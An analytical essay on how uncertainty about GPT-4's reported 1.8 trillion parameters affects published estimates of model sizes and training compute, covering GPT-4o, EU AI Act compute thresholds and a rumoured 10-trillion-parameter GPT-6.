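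In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter in December 2024, Erdil (2024) writes that parameter counts grew "from 175 billion to 1.8 trillion between GPT-3 and GPT-4". He gives no source for the 1.8 trillion figure and does not qualify it, although he warns that his estimate for a later model, GPT-4o, could easily be off by a factor of two.

Epoch's database didn't support his claim. A month later, Our World in Data reported that the largest parameter count in Epoch's records was 1.6 trillion, for a model called QMoE, which is smaller than the 1.8 trillion claimed for GPT-4. The article on Epoch's website gives the 1.8 trillion figure without showing a calculation, although a reader could reasonably assume that Epoch had estimated it by the methods in its documentation. The number is the same one that SemiAnalysis had published 17 months earlier.

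## Which estimates depend on the figure

Most published estimates that refer to GPT-4's scale would still hold if the 1.8 trillion figure were wrong, because they use its training compute, not its total parameter count. The main exceptions are claims about how the sizes of language models have changed. The most detailed of these is in Erdil's December 2024 article for Epoch AI.

### The size of GPT-4o

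Erdil argued that language models grew rapidly up to GPT-4 and then started to shrink. The first half of that claim depends on the 1.8 trillion figure, which makes GPT-4 10 times the size of GPT-3, released two years and nine months earlier. Erdil wrote that if growth had continued, there would have been models with "close to 10 trillion parameters" by December 2024. Growth at exactly the same rate would give about 8 trillion. But if GPT-4 had one trillion parameters, as Semafor reported, it was only 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, and the same extrapolation would give about 3 trillion.

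For the second half, Erdil needed to estimate the size of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. OpenAI served the November 2024 version at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these speeds and prices with an internal Epoch model of how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it. Allowing for OpenAI's markup, he judged that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2.

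Erdil's estimate of GPT-4o's size does not depend on GPT-4's parameter count, because a given speed and price limit how large a model can be. Suppose GPT-4 had one trillion parameters, with the same share of them active. A scaled-down copy that matched GPT-4o's speed and price would still have about 225 billion parameters (1.8 trillion divided by eight), not 125 billion (an eighth of one trillion). Erdil would have called it a bit less than a quarter of GPT-4's size instead of an eighth.

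Sparsity does change the answer, because speed and cost depend mostly on active parameters. Erdil doesn't say what share of GPT-4's parameters he took to be active. According to the leaked numbers, it is about 15%, or 277 billion, and an eighth of 277 billion is about 35 billion. If GPT-4 had eight experts instead of 16, its total would be 943 billion, and a scaled-down version with 35 billion active parameters would have only 118 billion in total. If GPT-4o was sparser than GPT-4, its total could be far above 200 billion.

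A later remark by Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis report on GPT-4, suggests it was. In a mid-2026 episode of Sequoia's podcast, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he said that GPT-4o was "roughly the same size, slightly smaller than DeepSeek V3", a Chinese open model. DeepSeek V3 has about 700 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, according to the chip designer Reiner Pope on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Dylan Patel gave no number for GPT-4o, but "slightly smaller" suggests something like 600 billion, which is three times Erdil's estimate and outside his factor of 2.

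The two estimates are much closer on active parameters, at about 35 billion for Erdil's scaled-down GPT-4 and 37 billion for DeepSeek V3. Erdil may have been roughly right about how much computation GPT-4o uses per token and wrong about its total parameters, because he assumed GPT-4o was no sparser than GPT-4. This is speculative, since Dylan Patel named no source and didn't say whether he meant total or active parameters. He made the remark in passing, while arguing that Western labs fit their models to their chips just as DeepSeek does but don't talk about it.

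The disagreement has little effect on estimates of the energy a GPT-4o reply takes, because those estimates depend mostly on the number of active parameters. It matters more for estimates of memory, since 200 billion parameters at two bytes each fit on five 80-gigabyte chips, while 600 billion need 15.

Erdil's claim that frontier models had become about an order of magnitude smaller also depends heavily on the figure. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, the drop is ninefold if GPT-4o has 200 billion and threefold if it has 600 billion. If GPT-4 has only one trillion and GPT-4o has 600 billion, the drop is less than twofold. His broader point, that developers no longer needed such a large model to match GPT-4, is more secure because some of the evidence comes from published sizes. Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B are dense models with 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both did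 better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. Both are smaller than even the lowest reported figure for GPT-4's active parameters.

Erdil also gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Scoring this forecast would require knowing the size of GPT-4 and the sizes of models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, which their developers haven't published. A model with 1.4 trillion parameters would count towards the forecast if GPT-4 has one trillion and against it if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion.

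It is also unclear which models belong to the next generation. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, but it built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Erdil also put a 60% chance on frontier models growing less than tenfold in the three years after that generation, but nobody outside the labs knows the starting sizes.

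### Estimates that use training compute

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries. The threshold comes from the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models above it. GPT-4 is on the list at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch also used it to find other candidates. Epoch's staff searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all of which they took to be above the threshold.

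Epoch gives two reasons for including Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from March 2024, on the list at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first is its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fitted a curve linking compute to performance in models whose compute it knew, then found the compute that matched Opus's score. It took the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure for Opus could easily be 7 × 10²⁴, under the threshold. The second reason is that Opus is "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4". If GPT-4's compute were at the bottom of Epoch's interval, at 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this similarity would be a reason to leave Opus off the list.

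In his December 2025 article, Lee uses GPT-4's training compute as a unit. He calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre, then the largest, could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, or around 70 in the time it took to train the original. He expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to be capable of over 225 a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 had used 1.6 times as much compute as Epoch estimates, these monthly figures would fall to about 14 and 140. The tenfold increase would stay the same, because GPT-4's compute cancels out of the ratio.

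Some calculations don't use a FLOP count or GPT-4's parameter and token counts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 newsletter article, starts from the leaked figure of 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. One H100 does the work of about three A100s, so a run 100 times as large would need 25,000 × 100 / 3, or roughly 800,000 H100s, for the same length of time.

Training costs work the same way, since developers pay for chip time. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days takes 57 million chip-hours, which at an illustrative $1 per hour would cost $57 million however many parameters the model had. Epoch sometimes reverses this calculation to estimate compute from cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

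Epoch AI's claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on a figure for GPT-4. Epoch uses GPT-4 only to show how slowly compute had grown. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times as much compute as it did, while the largest training runs were growing by 5 times per year, which would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. Halving the estimate of GPT-4's compute would turn "less than 3 times" into "less than 6 times", which is still far short of 56.

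Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a forecast on the same kind of trend. In his 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness, he measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He uses Epoch's estimates of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The top of the GPT-4 range is five times the bottom, but over the four years from GPT-2 this only changes the growth rate from 6.7 times per year to 10. Both rates are faster than the long-run trend he projects forward, half an order of magnitude (about 3 times) per year. The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute is therefore not a serious problem for his forecast that human-level AI was plausible by 2027, though the forecast could fail for many other reasons.

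The main result of Cotra and Denain's analysis of OpenAI's loss figures doesn't use a compute estimate. They plotted each model's log-perplexity against its release date and fitted two straight lines. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-4 is one of the points on the earlier line, and its position depends only on its release date and log-perplexity.

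In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains the change. On this view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a surplus of computing power all at once. Testing this explanation would require the training compute of each model, which for GPT-4 would have to be an outside estimate.

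### What 440 billion active parameters would change

Hotz's version of GPT-4 is a useful test of how much an error could matter. If the model used two of its eight sets of weights for each token, it had 440 billion active parameters instead of 277 billion, and nearly the same total. The counting method then gives

6 × 440 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 1.6 times the result from the leaked numbers. The hardware method still gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP because it doesn't use the parameter count. For the two methods to agree, the chips would have had to run at 54% of their peak speed, slightly above Epoch's typical range.

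| Result | 277 billion active | 440 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, by counting | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training compute, from hardware | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Growth in counted compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 4.7 times per year | 5.5 times per year |
| A model with 40% of GPT-4's counted compute | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The growth rate changes by only 18% because the calculation spreads the extra factor of 1.6 over 2.75 years. Over six years it would change by 8%. It would change even less in a trend fitted to many models, where GPT-4 is only one point. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times per year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 1.6 in about three and a half months.

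The last row of the table describes a real model, Inflection-2.5, which Inflection AI said it trained with 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Any estimate for GPT-4 above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put Inflection-2.5 over the threshold, and the counting method would put it well over if GPT-4 had 440 billion active parameters.

Epoch AI didn't rely on this calculation. It listed Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP because Inflection AI had reported using that much compute for its previous model, which scored lower on benchmarks. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are under the threshold but can't confidently rule out. Developers know how much compute they used, so the law can work without these estimates, but outsiders checking which models it covers often have no better source.

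### GPT-6 and the 10 trillion rumour

In August 2026 the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 published *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, which reported leakers' claims that GPT-6, also known as Astra, might have 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI had not yet released the model. The article compared the rumoured size with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and concluded that GPT-6 would be more than five times as large.

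The article first presents the 10 trillion figure for GPT-6 as conditional, but later describes the increase as a leap in order of magnitude without that condition. With 10 trillion parameters, GPT-6 would have 5.6 times as many as GPT-4 if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion, and 10 times as many if GPT-4 has one trillion. If the GPT-6 rumour is also off by a factor of 2 in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 20.

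The article also treats the rumoured size as a sign that OpenAI had pretrained at unprecedented scale. That may be true, but the parameter counts don't show it. If GPT-6 had 10 trillion parameters but used no more of them per token than GPT-4, training it on the same number of tokens would take about the same compute.

The comparison is more informative about memory. At two bytes per parameter, 10 trillion parameters would fill 250 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 46 for GPT-4 if the leaked numbers are right. Dylan Patel told Sequoia that if OpenAI's models reached that size, he didn't think they would fit on Cerebras's chips with a long context (a large amount of text handled at once).
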